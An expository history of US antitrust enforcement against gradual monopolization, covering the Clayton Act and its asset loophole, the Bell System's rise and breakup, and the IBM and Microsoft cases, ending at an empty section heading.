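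The United States Steel Corporation was just as hard to classify. In 1901 it put about 180 once-independent businesses under one control. Some of the combinations it absorbed had controlled 80 to 95 percent of particular products. But its share of the domestic steel business as a whole fell from 50.1 to 40.9 percent in its first ten years, so it never crossed the two-thirds line for the whole industry. From 1907 its head, Elbert Gary, held dinners at which competitors coordinated prices.

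In *United States v. United States Steel Corporation* (1920), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the company by four votes to three. The majority took the dinners as a sign of weakness, since a company that controlled prices would not need its rivals' help. The dissenters saw them as one more offence by a company whose formation had been illegal from the start.

The majority also wrote that the Sherman Act was directed against monopoly, "not against an expectation of it". A firm halfway to monopoly faced little legal risk, except under the narrow rule against attempts to monopolize.

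### The laws of 1914

Congress had already tried to fill this gap for new mergers. The Clayton Act of 1914 rested on incipiency, the principle that the law may stop a practice or merger that threatens to create a monopoly before one exists. *Legislative History of the Federal Antitrust Laws and Related Statutes* (Kintner, 1978) reprints a 1949 House committee report that quotes the explanation given by the Senate committee behind the bill. In language that fairly describes gradual accumulation, the Senate committee said it aimed at practices that "singly and in themselves" the older laws did not usually cover, in order to stop monopolies "in their incipiency and before consummation".

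The act restricted price discrimination, contracts that barred customers from buying a competitor's goods, and shared directors between competing companies. Its merger clause, Section 7, forbade a company from buying a competitor's stock where the effect "may be" to substantially lessen competition or tend to create a monopoly. The words "may be" let the government act against a likely harm before it happened.

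A second law created the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and banned unfair methods of competition, so that officials could pursue tactics Congress had not thought of. The law was weak for about twenty years after Congress passed it. Lamoreaux writes that courts dismissed most of the commission's complaints in the early 1920s and that business interests essentially captured it later in the decade. By 1935 the commission was winning most of the cases that judges reviewed.

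### The asset loophole, 1914–1950

Section 7 covered purchases of a company's stock but not of its assets, such as plants, machinery and brands. The omission seemed minor in 1914 because most mergers began with one company buying another's shares. But companies adapted by buying rivals' assets instead of their stock, which joined the businesses even more permanently.

Two Supreme Court rulings widened the gap. In 1926 the Court held that the FTC could not undo a deal if a company had bought a competitor's stock illegally but used it to take over the physical assets before the commission filed a complaint. In 1934 it extended this to companies that took over the assets before the commission's final order, so a company that had broken the law could stop the FTC from undoing the deal by finishing the merger while its case was still pending.

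Members of Congress introduced bills to close the loophole every year from 1945 to 1948. The House Judiciary Committee approved such a bill twice, but neither version got past the committee that controls which bills reach the floor. According to the 1949 report in Kintner's collection, at least 2,500 manufacturing and mining companies disappeared through mergers between 1940 and 1947, and 93 percent of the firms bought had assets of less than $1 million. Thirteen of the country's 200 largest industrial corporations each bought more than ten companies. Most of these deals were too small to cause alarm, but together the companies that disappeared had held 5.5 percent of all manufacturing assets. In a few trades, such as steel drums, very large corporations took over almost the whole industry.

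The committee believed the whole economy was becoming steadily more concentrated. Lamoreaux reviews later measurements and finds no clear trend, so the committee probably overstated the national danger. Its examples of particular industries are more convincing.

In 1950 the Celler–Kefauver Act extended Section 7 to purchases of assets. This closed a loophole that had been open for 36 years, 24 of them after the first ruling that exposed it. The act also made clear that the section covered mergers between firms that did not compete, such as a manufacturer and a chain of shops.

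### Advance notice, 1976

The government used the new law vigorously. *Do We Want a New, Tough Antimerger Law?* (1980) credits it with a dramatic fall in mergers between competitors and between suppliers and customers. Companies turned to conglomerate mergers, which join unrelated businesses, and a new merger wave peaked in the late 1960s. The law reached few of these deals, because a steelmaker that buys an insurer gains size without gaining share in either market. This was a gap in the law only if size is dangerous even without control of a market.

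The law also did not generally require companies to tell the government before they merged, so officials might find out only after the companies had combined their staff and plants, when separating them was slow and costly. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 made companies notify the FTC and the Justice Department of large mergers in advance and wait while officials reviewed them. By then, Congress had been trying to stop monopolies early for 62 years. Smaller deals remained exempt, including many of the technology companies' later purchases.

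### A series of small purchases

Marlow, an invented brickmaker, has 20 percent of its market and each year buys a rival that has 2 percent. If nothing else changes, Marlow has 68 percent after 24 purchases. The table compares three simple rules that an enforcer might use to stop it.

| The enforcer blocks a purchase if | First purchase blocked | Marlow's final share |
|---|---|---|
| It adds more than 5 points | None | 68% after 24 years |
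| All of Marlow's purchases so far add more than 5 points in total | Third | 24% |
| It takes Marlow above 30 percent | Sixth | 30% |

The first rule fails because it applies to each purchase separately. The other two work because they count what Marlow already owns, but they depend on somebody keeping track. If no purchase is large enough to report and officials first notice Marlow in year 10, it will already have 40 percent. To apply the 30 percent rule, they would have to undo five completed mergers.

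Section 7 of the Clayton Act sets no numerical threshold for blocking a merger. In its 1962 ruling against the Brown Shoe Company, the U.S. Supreme Court said Congress had left enforcers to weigh a range of economic factors. The Court also upheld a finding that the shoe industry was going through a "cumulative series" of mergers. Brown owned no shops before 1951 and had acquired 845 by 1956, yet the four largest manufacturers together made only about 23 percent of the country's shoes. Judges could therefore consider a pattern of purchases and step in well before any company had a monopoly.

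*The Forgotten Anti-Monopoly Law*, a law review article, argues that the statute lets courts block more mergers than they have. The ban on mergers that may "tend to create a monopoly" does not require a substantial effect, so on the article's reading it covers any purchase reasonably likely to move a firm appreciably towards monopoly power. Federal agencies litigated 27 merger cases to the end in the 2010s, and courts decided none of them under that ban. Even this reading might not cover Marlow, because a judge could decide that 2 percent is not an appreciable step unless the earlier purchases count too.

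### Does early action punish success?

Stopping Marlow at its third purchase does harm if it never meant to make a fourth. It might have run those plants better than their owners did, and nobody can prove that it would have kept buying. The majority in the steel case feared a similar injustice when they asked whether business activities were "to be encouraged when militant, and suppressed or regulated when triumphant". That worry is also why being large is not illegal in itself.

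Government lawyers in the same case replied that the law left normal growth alone. They argued that a large company with real advantages would grow by winning customers, and that Congress had banned only the shortcut of combining with competitors. Even the dissenting U.S. Supreme Court justices who wanted to break up the steel company said they had no objection to size that came from natural growth. The courts also let a failing firm sell itself to a competitor when no other buyer was likely, so early action did not have to mean closing plants that a rival could save.

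This answer works well for mergers. If Marlow makes better bricks, it can still gain two points a year by selling more of them, though new kilns may cost it more than buying a rival's would have. The answer is weaker for the other practices in the Clayton Act, because an exclusive contract may both win customers with a lower price and shut out competitors. Marlow could also become a monopoly without mergers. If it reached 68 percent entirely by selling more bricks, Section 7 would never apply, and the government would have only the Sherman Act.

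## The Bell telephone monopoly, 1907–1984

The American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T) and the local telephone companies it controlled were known as the Bell System. AT&T bought many of its competitors in the same years that Congress was passing laws to stop monopolies early. From 1921 those laws hardly affected it, because Congress let a regulator approve telephone mergers instead. Officials noticed Bell's purchases before it was dominant, but took another seventy years to break it up.

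### Rebuilding a lost monopoly

Bell's first monopoly rested on patents. Alexander Graham Bell patented the telephone in 1876, and his companies filed about 600 infringement suits against other firms. The main patents expired in 1893 and 1894. Roughly 6,000 independent telephone companies then opened, mostly in towns that Bell had never wired, according to Broadband Breakfast's *The Kingsbury Commitment Promised Competition. AT&T Got 98% of Long Distance*. Annual growth in the number of telephones rose from about 6 percent to 20 percent.

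Competition helped customers but was inconvenient. Many towns had two telephone systems, and customers of one could not call customers of the other, so some businesses kept two telephones. Even so, Janson and Yoo (2013) point out in *The Wires Go to War* that a customer could typically subscribe to both systems for less than Bell alone had charged during its monopoly.

By 1907 Bell's share of American telephones had fallen to about half, and its profits had collapsed. Bankers led by J. P. Morgan took control of AT&T and made Theodore Vail its president. Vail stopped trying to outbuild the independent telephone companies and offered to buy those that competed directly with Bell. If an owner refused to sell, Bell might offer to leave the town and connect the company to its long-distance lines, provided the company promised not to expand. Bell denied long-distance connections to local companies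 that kept competing. In 1909 AT&T also bought a controlling stake of about 30 percent in Western Union, the dominant telegraph company.

Vail justified the purchases with the slogan "One Policy, One System, Universal Service". He used "universal service" to mean that every subscriber should be able to call every other, not that everyone should have a cheap telephone. He accepted that such a system would be a monopoly and invited the government to regulate its rates.

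Vail was right that a divided network was worth less to its users. If one company in a town has 600 subscribers and the other has 400, nobody can call all 1,000. But competing companies could have solved this by connecting their wires instead of merging. The argument that a single company would be cheaper to run was also weak at the time. Operators connected calls by hand, and one operator could reach only about 10,000 lines, so a growing city needed more exchanges and costly cables between them. An AT&T vice president told Congress in 1919 that profit per telephone fell as the number of telephones rose.

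| Year | Bell's share of US telephones |
|---|---|
| 1894 | Nearly all |
| 1902 | 56% |
| 1907 | 51% |
| 1912 | 58% |
| 1921 | 64% |
| 1922 | 66% |
| 1939 | 83% |

The shares for 1902, 1912 and 1922 are calculated from Scherer's telephone counts. The 1907 figure comes from the census, and the others from Broadband Breakfast.

### The Kingsbury Commitment

Independent telephone companies complained to the Justice Department. One owner warned that Bell's declared aim was to buy or crowd out every competitor, even though each purchase affected only one state. President William Howard Taft's lawyers had just won the case that broke up Standard Oil, but they treated each telephone merger separately. In 1912 the attorney general became more suspicious and asked AT&T to delay pending purchases until after the presidential election. He then referred the complaints to the Interstate Commerce Commission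 (ICC), the federal regulator of railroads and telephones, which eventually dropped its investigation.

In December 1913, AT&T settled with the government. Its vice president, Nathan Kingsbury, promised in a letter that the company would sell its Western Union shares, stop buying direct competitors, and connect independents to its long-distance lines. The attorney general and President Woodrow Wilson both called the settlement a victory for competition.

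AT&T gave up little apart from Western Union. It kept all the telephone companies it had already bought, and it could still buy independents that did not compete with it. The long-distance connection was available only for calls between exchanges more than fifty miles apart and cost ten cents extra. The whole call had to travel on Bell's wires, and a Bell customer could not use the connection to call an independent's customer. In 1917 the Justice Department let Bell buy competitors if it sold an equal number of telephone connections to independents elsewhere. Bell and the independents could then trade territory until each was the only telephone company in its towns.

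Janson and Yoo think the commitment nevertheless slowed Bell more than the commitment's critics admit, and the market shares support this view. Bell's share grew by about 1.4 percentage points a year between 1907 and 1912, 0.6 points a year between 1912 and 1921, and 1.1 points a year from then until 1939.

### The government takes over the telephones

Albert Burleson, Wilson's postmaster general, had campaigned since 1913 for the government to own the telephone system. In January 1918 a congressman introduced a bill for permanent federal operation, but it died in committee. On June 27 the same congressman's proposal for a temporary wartime takeover came before the House, which passed it 222 to 4. Wilson signed it on July 16, and the government took control on July 31. That was 34 days after the second proposal appeared and at most seven months after the first.

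Vail told colleagues that he had never felt so helpless. But the Post Office had nobody who could run a telephone network, so Burleson kept Bell's managers. He also guaranteed AT&T's usual dividend. Burleson shared Vail's belief in a single telephone system, and he ordered competing companies to draw up plans to merge. He approved 34 mergers, which were negotiated by a two-man committee. One of the men he put on it was Kingsbury, who had promised five years earlier that AT&T would stop buying its competitors.

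He also raised telephone rates, which angered the public and the state regulators whose authority he had overridden. Telephone workers went on strike in New England. Congress returned the system to its owners on July 31, 1919, and public ownership never again had serious support. The government had shown it could take over the whole industry within weeks, but it used that power to speed up the mergers it had tried to restrain in 1913.

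In 1921 the Willis-Graham Act ended the restriction on purchases and let telephone companies merge with the approval of the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC). Some independents had also wanted this change, because the Kingsbury Commitment had stopped them from selling to Bell on good terms. The ICC approved 271 of 274 requests between 1921 and 1934.

### How a regulator comes to protect a monopoly

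In 1934 the new Federal Communications Commission (FCC) replaced the ICC as the industry's federal regulator. Its staff investigated Bell and reported in 1939 that the company had been slow to introduce automatic dialling and better handsets. But the commission did not try to end the monopoly. Like the state regulators, it oversaw a system of prices that depended on Bell facing little competition.

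Bell charged more than cost for long-distance calls and used the surplus to keep local service cheap. Suppose a telephone company serves 1,000 households. Each local line costs $12 a month to run, but the company charges $9, so it loses $3,000 a month. It also carries 10,000 long-distance calls a month, which cost 50 cents each and sell for 80 cents, and this $3,000 surplus covers the loss. If a competitor offers the same calls for 60 cents and takes half of them, the company is $1,500 short and asks the regulator to let it add $1.50 to every household's monthly bill. The regulator can see that competition has made long-distance calls cheaper, but keeping the competitor out is easier than facing complaints from 1,000 households about higher bills.

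The FCC therefore had reason to listen when Bell asked for protection. After the Second World War, several companies, including Philco and Raytheon, planned microwave radio networks to carry long-distance signals. According to Scherer, Bell developed its own system at record speed, refused to connect its network to theirs, and persuaded the FCC to reserve important frequencies for public telephone and telegraph carriers. Regulators also let Bell forbid customers to attach other firms' equipment to its lines. When the government later sued, AT&T argued that the FCC had approved the practices at issue.

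The armed forces depended on Bell for weapons and military research. Its research company, Bell Laboratories, had developed radar during the Second World War and then ran Sandia, a main centre for nuclear weapons development. The armed forces had little to gain from cheaper telephones, and a breakup might have disrupted this work.

### The 1949 suit and the 1956 decree

In January 1949 the Justice Department sued AT&T under the Sherman Act. It wanted AT&T to give up Western Electric, which made nearly all of Bell's equipment, and Western Electric to be split into three competing companies. It also asked the court to make Bell's local companies buy equipment by competitive bidding and Bell license its patents for reasonable fees.

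The Defense Department got the case suspended in 1952, arguing that the country needed Bell for the Korean War. In 1953 Defense Secretary Charles Wilson wrote to the attorney general that separating Western Electric from Bell would threaten national security. A congressional investigation later found that the president of Bell Laboratories had drafted the letter. The attorney general invited AT&T to suggest concessions that would do it "no real injury", and AT&T sent him a list in June 1954. The consent decree of January 1956 broadly followed that list.

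The Federal Judicial Center's *The Breakup of "Ma Bell"* recounts that the FCC had also told the Justice Department that a sale of Western Electric was unnecessary. The commission's reasons are less clear. One may have been that a dispute over Bell's structure could upset the price system described above, which kept local bills low. To support a sale, the commission would also have had to admit that its own supervision was not enough.

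The decree let AT&T keep Western Electric. It required AT&T to license its existing patents for free and later ones for a reasonable fee, and barred it from any business other than telecommunications. Government lawyers called the decree a major victory. A House committee concluded in 1959 that it was "devoid of merit" because Western Electric remained Bell's exclusive supplier.

### What the free patents achieved

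The licensing rule mattered more than the committee expected, though mostly in other industries. It opened 7,820 patents, about 1.3 percent of those in force in the United States. In *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017) measured how many inventors built on them. They matched 4,533 Bell patents published before the lawsuit with 70,180 patents that other firms had published in the same year and field and that had been cited equally often before 1949. They then counted how often other companies' new patents cited each group.

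Citations to the two groups of patents kept pace until 1954. In the first five years of free licensing, citations to the Bell patents rose by 17 percent relative to the others, or about 1,000 citations. Young and small companies and individual inventors accounted for more than two thirds of the increase. The measure is rough because patent examiners add some citations, but they had no obvious reason to suddenly favour Bell's patents.

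Watzinger and colleagues found no increase in innovation in telecommunications, the industry the government had sued over. A small firm could now use Bell's patents to make a telephone, but it had no one to sell it to, because Bell's local companies bought their equipment from Western Electric and would not connect a customer's telephone from any other maker. Bell did not control the customers outside telecommunications, where 58 percent of the patents had their main use. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chipmaker Intel, later said that the 1949 suit had allowed the commercial semiconductor industry to start.

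### The suit that broke up Bell

The FCC began to let in competitors in 1968, when it ruled that customers could attach other makers' equipment to Bell's network. But AT&T insisted that customers protect the network with a coupling device that it supplied, and equipment makers complained that AT&T was slow to supply the devices. In 1969 the FCC let a small company called MCI carry calls between business offices in St. Louis and Chicago. MCI still needed Bell's local lines to reach its customers, and Bell's local companies could charge it more than they charged AT&T's own long-distance division. When MCI tried to offer ordinary long-distance calls, the FCC refused permission, and a federal appeals court overruled the FCC in 1977.

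The Justice Department filed a new suit against AT&T on November 20, 1974. Many of its lawyers had been waiting since the 1960s for a chance to sue the company again, and the attorney general, William Saxbe, wanted to restore public confidence in the department after Watergate. The department asked the court to separate both Western Electric and the local telephone companies from AT&T. Disputes over jurisdiction and evidence delayed the case for two and a half years, and the trial did not begin until January 1981.

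Bell's defenders in government tried to stop this case too. The Defense Department warned again about national security. The Commerce Department thought the country needed an intact AT&T to compete with Japan, and a task force from several departments formally recommended that President Ronald Reagan drop the suit. Reagan left the decision to William Baxter, a former law professor who headed the Justice Department's antitrust division. Baxter refused to drop it because he believed that a company with steady profits from regulated local service would always be tempted to use those profits against its competitors in other markets.

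In September 1981 Judge Harold Greene refused to dismiss the case and wrote that the government's evidence showed Bell had broken the law in many ways over a long period. AT&T settled on January 8, 1982, the same day the government dropped its long-running case against the computer company IBM. On January 1, 1984, AT&T gave up its 22 local companies, which became seven regional ones. The regional companies had to offer every long-distance carrier equal access to their lines and could not make telephone equipment.

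AT&T kept its long-distance business, Western Electric and Bell Laboratories, and gained the right to sell computers. Most newspapers reported the settlement as a victory for the company because it had kept its most profitable businesses. But AT&T failed in computers and spun off Western Electric in 1996. In 2005 one of the regional companies bought what was left of AT&T for $16 billion and took its name.

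### Did the breakup help?

The breakup had mixed results for telephone customers. Local rates rose because long-distance calls no longer subsidised them, and customers reported being less satisfied with the service.

The evidence on innovation is more favourable. Watzinger and Schnitzer (2022), in *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*, compared patenting in two sets of narrow technology groups defined by the patent office. The first set was 232 groups in which Bell had received at least five patents between 1965 and 1974, and the second was 6,144 closely related groups in which it had received fewer. Patenting followed similar trends in both sets until 1982. Over the next eight years, it was 19 percent higher in the first set than the comparison would predict, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 7 to 31 percent. That comes to 1,065 extra patents a year, or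 2.6 percent of all patents granted to American inventors.

Other companies produced all of the increase. Bell's own patents fell by about 24 percent relative to a weighted average of IBM, Kodak and General Electric, though its number of highly cited patents rose. IBM makes up almost half of that average and had just escaped its own antitrust case, so this part of the study is less reliable than the rest.

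The main result could also reflect a boom in computers and data networks that would have happened anyway. Watzinger and Schnitzer checked this by leaving out software and data patents, and still found an increase of 16 percent. The former Bell companies' buying habits also fit their explanation. Western Electric's share of their equipment purchases fell from 92 percent in 1982 to 58 percent in 1986, so outside inventors could now sell to them.

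The findings suggest that Americans missed out on inventions while Bell was intact. Bell Laboratories developed an answering machine in 1934, but AT&T's managers kept it secret because they feared that people would call less if a machine might record them. Schnitzer and Watzinger add that Finns could buy mobile phones two years before Americans, although Bell had developed much of the technology.

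Some people think a simple equal-access rule would have worked as well as the breakup. If Bell's local companies had to connect every carrier and every safe device on the same terms, competitors could reach customers no matter who owned the lines. Scherer comes close to this view, crediting most of the technical progress after 1982 to the FCC's decisions to open the network rather than to the breakup. He also found that productivity in the telephone industry grew by about 6 percent a year both before and after the breakup.

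The patent study cannot show whether an equal-access rule would have worked without the breakup, because the settlement imposed both and the 19 percent measures their combined effect. Bell's record makes that doubtful. The FCC opened the network to other makers' telephones in 1968 but took until 1979 to replace Bell's coupling devices with a neutral safety test. Under an equal-access rule for long-distance calls, Bell's local managers would have had the same reason to delay, since their parent company gained money from every month that MCI waited for a connection. After the breakup, the regional companies had no long-distance business to favour.

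### The five dates

Bell's share of American telephones passed two thirds again in about 1922, after it had rebuilt its monopoly. Its share of telephone property, measured by value, had passed two thirds earlier. A wartime document, the Woodrow Wilson Presidential Library's *Government Assumption of Control over Telegraph, Telephone, and Cable Systems*, put Bell's property at about $1.2 billion and that of all other telephone companies at no more than $400 million, so Bell held at least 75 percent of the total. The table therefore gives the date as 1918 to 1922. It dates public alarm to 1913, when the independents' complaints, the antitrust settlement and the campaign for public ownership all made national news.

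| Event | Year | Delay ending at this date |
|---|---|---|
| ICC receives the complaints and investigates | 1913 | |
| Public alarm becomes widespread | 1913 | Notice: minus 9 to minus 5 years |
| Bell passes two thirds of US telephones | 1918–1922 | |
| Justice Department files the decisive suit | 1974 | Action: 61 years |
| Local companies separate from AT&T | 1984 | Court: 10 years |

The response time is 62 to 66 years. The breakup came 71 years after the first intervention in 1913 and 10 years after the decisive suit.

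The date of alarm is debatable, since the press in 1913 mostly opposed public ownership and many customers disliked having two telephone systems. If alarm began only with the criticism of the 1956 decree, the notice delay is 34 to 38 years and the action delay is 18. Counting the decree as an adequate remedy would make the response time 34 to 38 years, but Bell still had more than 80 percent of local service, long-distance service and equipment when the government sued again in 1974.

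The government noticed Bell's market power early but was slow to remedy it. When it first intervened, independent companies still had about four in ten of the country's telephones, and officials could have protected them by banning Bell from buying more of them and requiring it to connect fully with their networks. Instead, officials accepted a settlement that let Bell keep growing. By the time the Justice Department asked for a breakup in 1949, a regulator and the armed forces supported Bell.

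## IBM and Microsoft, 1969–2011

The Justice Department sued International Business Machines (IBM), the world's largest computer maker, and dropped the case without a remedy thirteen years later, on the day of the AT&T settlement. Microsoft, a small firm when IBM hired it to supply software for a personal computer, became the next company to dominate computing. The main case against Microsoft took about four and a half years, but the market at the centre of the dispute changed faster.

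### How IBM came to dominate computers

IBM was already the leading maker of punched-card machines when Remington Rand introduced the first commercial general-purpose electronic computer in 1951. IBM released its own in 1953 and retrained its large sales force to sell it. By 1955, according to Scherer, IBM had 75 percent of general-purpose computer installations. Customers then built their records and programs around IBM's formats, so switching to another brand meant redoing much of that work.

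In 1956 IBM settled an earlier antitrust suit, mostly about punched cards, by agreeing to license its patents and to sell its machines as well as lease them. Most customers still leased, because computers went out of date quickly. Leasing gave IBM a reason to hold back new models, since a customer who moved to a better machine stopped paying for the old one. Scherer says IBM tended to release a new machine only when a competitor's became a serious threat.

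In 1964 IBM announced System/360, a family of computers that could all run the same software. IBM's annual earnings more than doubled over the next five years, to $934 million. The company charged a single price for the computer, software and support, so customers had little reason to buy software from anyone else.

### Thirteen years of litigation

Competitors complained about IBM throughout the 1960s, and one of them, Control Data, sued in 1968. The Justice Department filed its own suit on January 17, 1969, the last working day of President Lyndon Johnson's administration, and asked for a breakup. The department objected to IBM charging a single price for hardware and software. It also accused IBM of selling "fighting machines" at very low profit wherever a competitor was doing well, and of announcing new computers it knew it could not deliver on time.

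The trial did not start until 1975. By then, more than half of the practices the government complained about involved products that had not existed in 1969, according to *The Ghosts of Antitrust Past* (Stapp, 2020). Judge David Edelstein put almost no limit on witnesses, and one of them testified for more than six months. Lawyers spent some days reading old testimony into the record. Kovacic reports 700 trial days, a transcript of more than 104,000 pages, 17,000 exhibits, and a cost to the government of almost $17 million before expert witness fees.

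Control Data did better on its own, settling with IBM in 1973. IBM sold it a computing-services business for $16 million, about a quarter of the business's market value. As part of the deal, Control Data gave IBM its database of IBM's alleged abuses, which the government had hoped to use, and IBM destroyed it.

William Baxter, who insisted on breaking up AT&T, reviewed the IBM case in 1981 and decided that continuing it would be "expensive and ultimately futile". By then IBM had lost its lead in the fastest scientific machines, Digital Equipment and others had beaten it in smaller computers, and the personal computer had arrived. The European Commission kept its own case going despite American objections. In 1984 IBM settled it by agreeing to sell most computer memory separately and to tell other manufacturers in advance how to connect their equipment to its machines.

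### Did the suit restrain IBM?

Baxter said that new technology had achieved what the government wanted from the suit. Thomas Watson Jr., who ran IBM when the suit began, wrote in his memoirs that the complaint had merit at the outset, but that technological change had since "etched away whatever monopoly power we may have had".

Stapp goes further and argues that the suit harmed customers. He quotes the law professor Richard Epstein, who says IBM kept its prices high to reduce its market share and look less like a monopolist. By Epstein's figures, IBM's share fell from about 50 percent in 1969 to 37 percent in 1982, and IBM cut its prices only after the case ended. The government put the share at about 70 percent, and it and IBM disputed how to define the market. If Epstein is right, the suit kept prices higher for computer buyers, but it also changed IBM's behaviour and left more business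 to its competitors, so it was not irrelevant.

IBM's decision to sell software separately is the best evidence that antitrust restrained the company, and Wu, in *Tech Dominance and the Policeman at the Elbow*, treats it as the clearest effect of the case. IBM's general counsel, Burke Marshall, told Watson that the company would lose if it had to defend in court its practice of charging a single price for hardware and software. In December 1968, hoping to avoid a suit, IBM announced that it would change this practice. The following June it offered 17 programs separately. Historians used to argue about the motive, but Watson's memoirs confirm that he acted on legal advice.

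*Captured Innovation* (2025), a law review article, says that the United States had no independent software companies at the end of 1968 and more than 6,000 by 1980. The first figure is doubtful because the same article describes a firm that had just received a patent on a sorting program. Wu calls the software business of the 1960s a cottage industry, which seems more accurate. The growth was still remarkable, and *Captured Innovation* gives a plausible reason for it. To sell its programs one by one, IBM had to define and document how each connected to the rest of the system. Outsiders could then write software that worked with the system and sell it to thousands of customers with compatible computers.

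Langlois, in *Memes and Myths of Antitrust*, replies that IBM would have sold its software separately anyway. Other manufacturers had begun to sell equipment that worked with System/360, and their customers were using IBM's software without paying for it. Watts Humphrey, an IBM engineer involved in the decision, recalled that managers wanted the change for competitive reasons as well as to prevent a suit. Langlois accepts that the legal threat may have sped up the change, and Wu does not claim to know that it would never have happened without the threat. They therefore disagree about how many years sooner the change came because of the threat, which nobody has measured.

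IBM also announced the change before the government sued, so the threat of a suit deserves more credit than the 700 days in court. The long trial may have discouraged IBM from reversing the change, because going back to a single price while the case was pending would have been a large legal risk.

There is less evidence that the suit affected the personal computer. IBM wanted to enter that market within a year and licensed an operating system from Microsoft, but did not ask for exclusive rights. Microsoft could therefore sell the same system to other manufacturers, and by 1986 their "clones" outsold IBM's machines. Wu suspects that fear of antitrust made IBM unusually passive with a much smaller supplier. But Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, said in a 1994 interview that Microsoft had insisted on keeping the right to license the system to others, and had charged IBM a low fixed fee in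 return.

Langlois adds that IBM saw no danger in letting Microsoft control the software, because hardly anyone expected personal computers to become important. He also says that IBM was enjoying its victory over the government when the machine appeared, but this is doubtful, because IBM launched it in August 1981 and Baxter did not drop the suit until January 1982. IBM could have both feared the government and misjudged the value of an operating system. But Watson himself linked the earlier software decision to legal advice, and no similar admission supports the story about Microsoft.

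### How Microsoft's dominance reinforced itself

An operating system runs a computer's basic functions and lets other programs use them. Microsoft's first one, MS-DOS, spread with the clones. Its successor, Windows, replaced typed commands with pictures and menus and became a great success with version 3.0 in May 1990. Around that time, Microsoft had 85 to 90 percent of the market for desktop operating systems.

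Software developers made this lead hard to challenge. Suppose 90,000 people use one operating system and 10,000 use another, and a developer has a program that one user in ten will buy for $50. The program will bring in $450,000 on the larger system and $50,000 on the smaller one. If adapting it to the smaller system costs $100,000, the developer won't do it. Buyers then choose the larger system because it has more programs, so next year the developer has even less reason to adapt anything. The smaller system would need 20,000 users for the developer to break even, and it might never reach that number even if it were the better product.

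Lawyers call this the applications barrier to entry. The D.C. Circuit's *United States of America v. Microsoft Corporation* (2001), the appeals ruling in the main case against the company, upheld the trial judge's finding that the barrier protected Windows. More than 70,000 programs ran on Windows, while IBM's competing system, OS/2, had about 2,500 at its peak. Microsoft objected that nobody uses 70,000 programs, but the judges replied that people also care about programs they may want later. They accepted that Microsoft might have won its position fairly, and asked only whether it had used unfair means to keep it.

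### The first inquiry and the 1995 decree

Microsoft added its own barrier by charging computer makers a royalty on every machine they sold, including machines that ran a competitor's operating system. If the royalty was $40, a maker who chose a rival system paid Microsoft $40 and also paid the rival. The rival would have had to give its system away just to match Microsoft's price.

The FTC began investigating in 1990 but reached no decision, and the Justice Department took over. In July 1994 the department filed a complaint and a settlement on the same day. The settlement banned the royalties on machines without Microsoft software but did little about the other practices in the complaint, so Judge Stanley Sporkin refused to approve it. An appeals court ruled that he had exceeded his authority, and another judge approved the settlement in August 1995, about five years after the inquiry began.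 By then the applications barrier was enough to protect Windows without the royalties.

The decree also limited Microsoft's power to make computer makers take other products along with Windows, but did not stop it from "developing integrated products". The government's draft had added "which offer technological advantages", but Microsoft bargained to have those words removed. Their removal let Microsoft argue that whatever it built into Windows was part of Windows, without having to show that combining two products improved them.

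### The browser threat

In November 1994 Netscape, a new company, released a test version of Navigator, a program for viewing websites. By 1996 it had about 85 percent of the browser market. Microsoft was worried because developers could write programs for a browser instead of for Windows. In the example above, a program written for a browser that ran on both systems would not need the $100,000 conversion. The developer could serve all 100,000 users, and the smaller system would lose its main disadvantage.

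According to the government, Microsoft offered to invest in Netscape in June 1995 if Netscape agreed not to compete with it in browsers for Windows 95. Netscape refused. Microsoft then waited until two months after Windows 95 went on sale to give Netscape technical information it needed. Microsoft also gave away its own browser, Internet Explorer, with Windows, and threatened to take away discounts or even Windows licences from computer makers who favoured Netscape's browser, Navigator.

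Netscape complained to the Justice Department in August 1996. In October 1997 the department asked a court to enforce the 1995 decree, arguing that Microsoft was forcing computer makers to take Internet Explorer. That December, Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson ordered Microsoft to stop while the case went on. This was the only early order that might have slowed Internet Explorer down. It was on hold during Microsoft's appeal, and in June 1998 the appeals court overturned it, relying on the decree's "integrated products" wording. Lawyers had negotiated that wording in 1994, before Netscape released its browser.

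### A fast case and a weak remedy

The Justice Department and 20 states had filed a much broader suit on May 18, 1998. Jackson was determined to avoid another IBM case, so he scheduled the trial to begin within four months, limited each side to 12 main witnesses, and made them submit most of their testimony in writing. The government hired David Boies, who had helped lead IBM's defence, as its chief trial lawyer. The trial began in October and took 76 days.

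In November 1999 Jackson found that Microsoft had monopoly power and had used it against Netscape and others. After four months of settlement talks failed, he ruled that Microsoft had broken the law, and on June 7, 2000, he ordered it to split into one company for operating systems and another for applications.

The D.C. Circuit reversed the breakup in June 2001 but upheld the most important finding, that Microsoft had illegally maintained its monopoly in operating systems. It rejected the claim that the company had tried to monopolize browsers, and sent the question of whether tying Internet Explorer to Windows was illegal back to the lower court. The judges cancelled the breakup because they had rejected part of the case behind it, because Jackson had refused to hear evidence about remedies, and because he had given secret interviews to journalists in which he insulted Microsoft's executives.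 They sent the case to a different judge.

The judges thought three years from complaint to appeal was quick for such a large case. They were more concerned that six years had passed since the first conduct at issue, because "six years seems like an eternity in the computer industry". They warned that by the time a court acts, an order against particular conduct may come too late to matter, and a breakup may have to restore competition in a market that has changed completely.

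The new George W. Bush administration settled with Microsoft in November 2001, and Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly approved the settlement a year later. Microsoft had to license Windows on published terms and could not punish computer makers for installing competing software. It also had to disclose how its own programs connected to Windows. The settlement did not break up the company or make it separate Internet Explorer from Windows. Several states asked for tougher terms but got little. The Colorado Attorney General's *Lessons from Microsoft* (2025), a speech on the case, credits nine other states with one useful addition, a requirement that Microsoft disclose how Windows communicated with other companies' servers.

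Oversight was meant to last five years, but the court extended it until 2011. The economist Carl Shapiro, whom the Colorado Attorney General quotes, concluded that the remedy had failed because it stopped the illegal conduct but did nothing significant to restore competition.

Microsoft also took a risk during the trial by building its media player into Windows in May 1999, while the government was suing it for doing much the same with a browser. The European Commission responded in 2004 by ordering Microsoft to offer a version of Windows without the player and to disclose more technical information than the American courts had required. A European court refused to suspend the order while Microsoft appealed.

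### The browser market during the case

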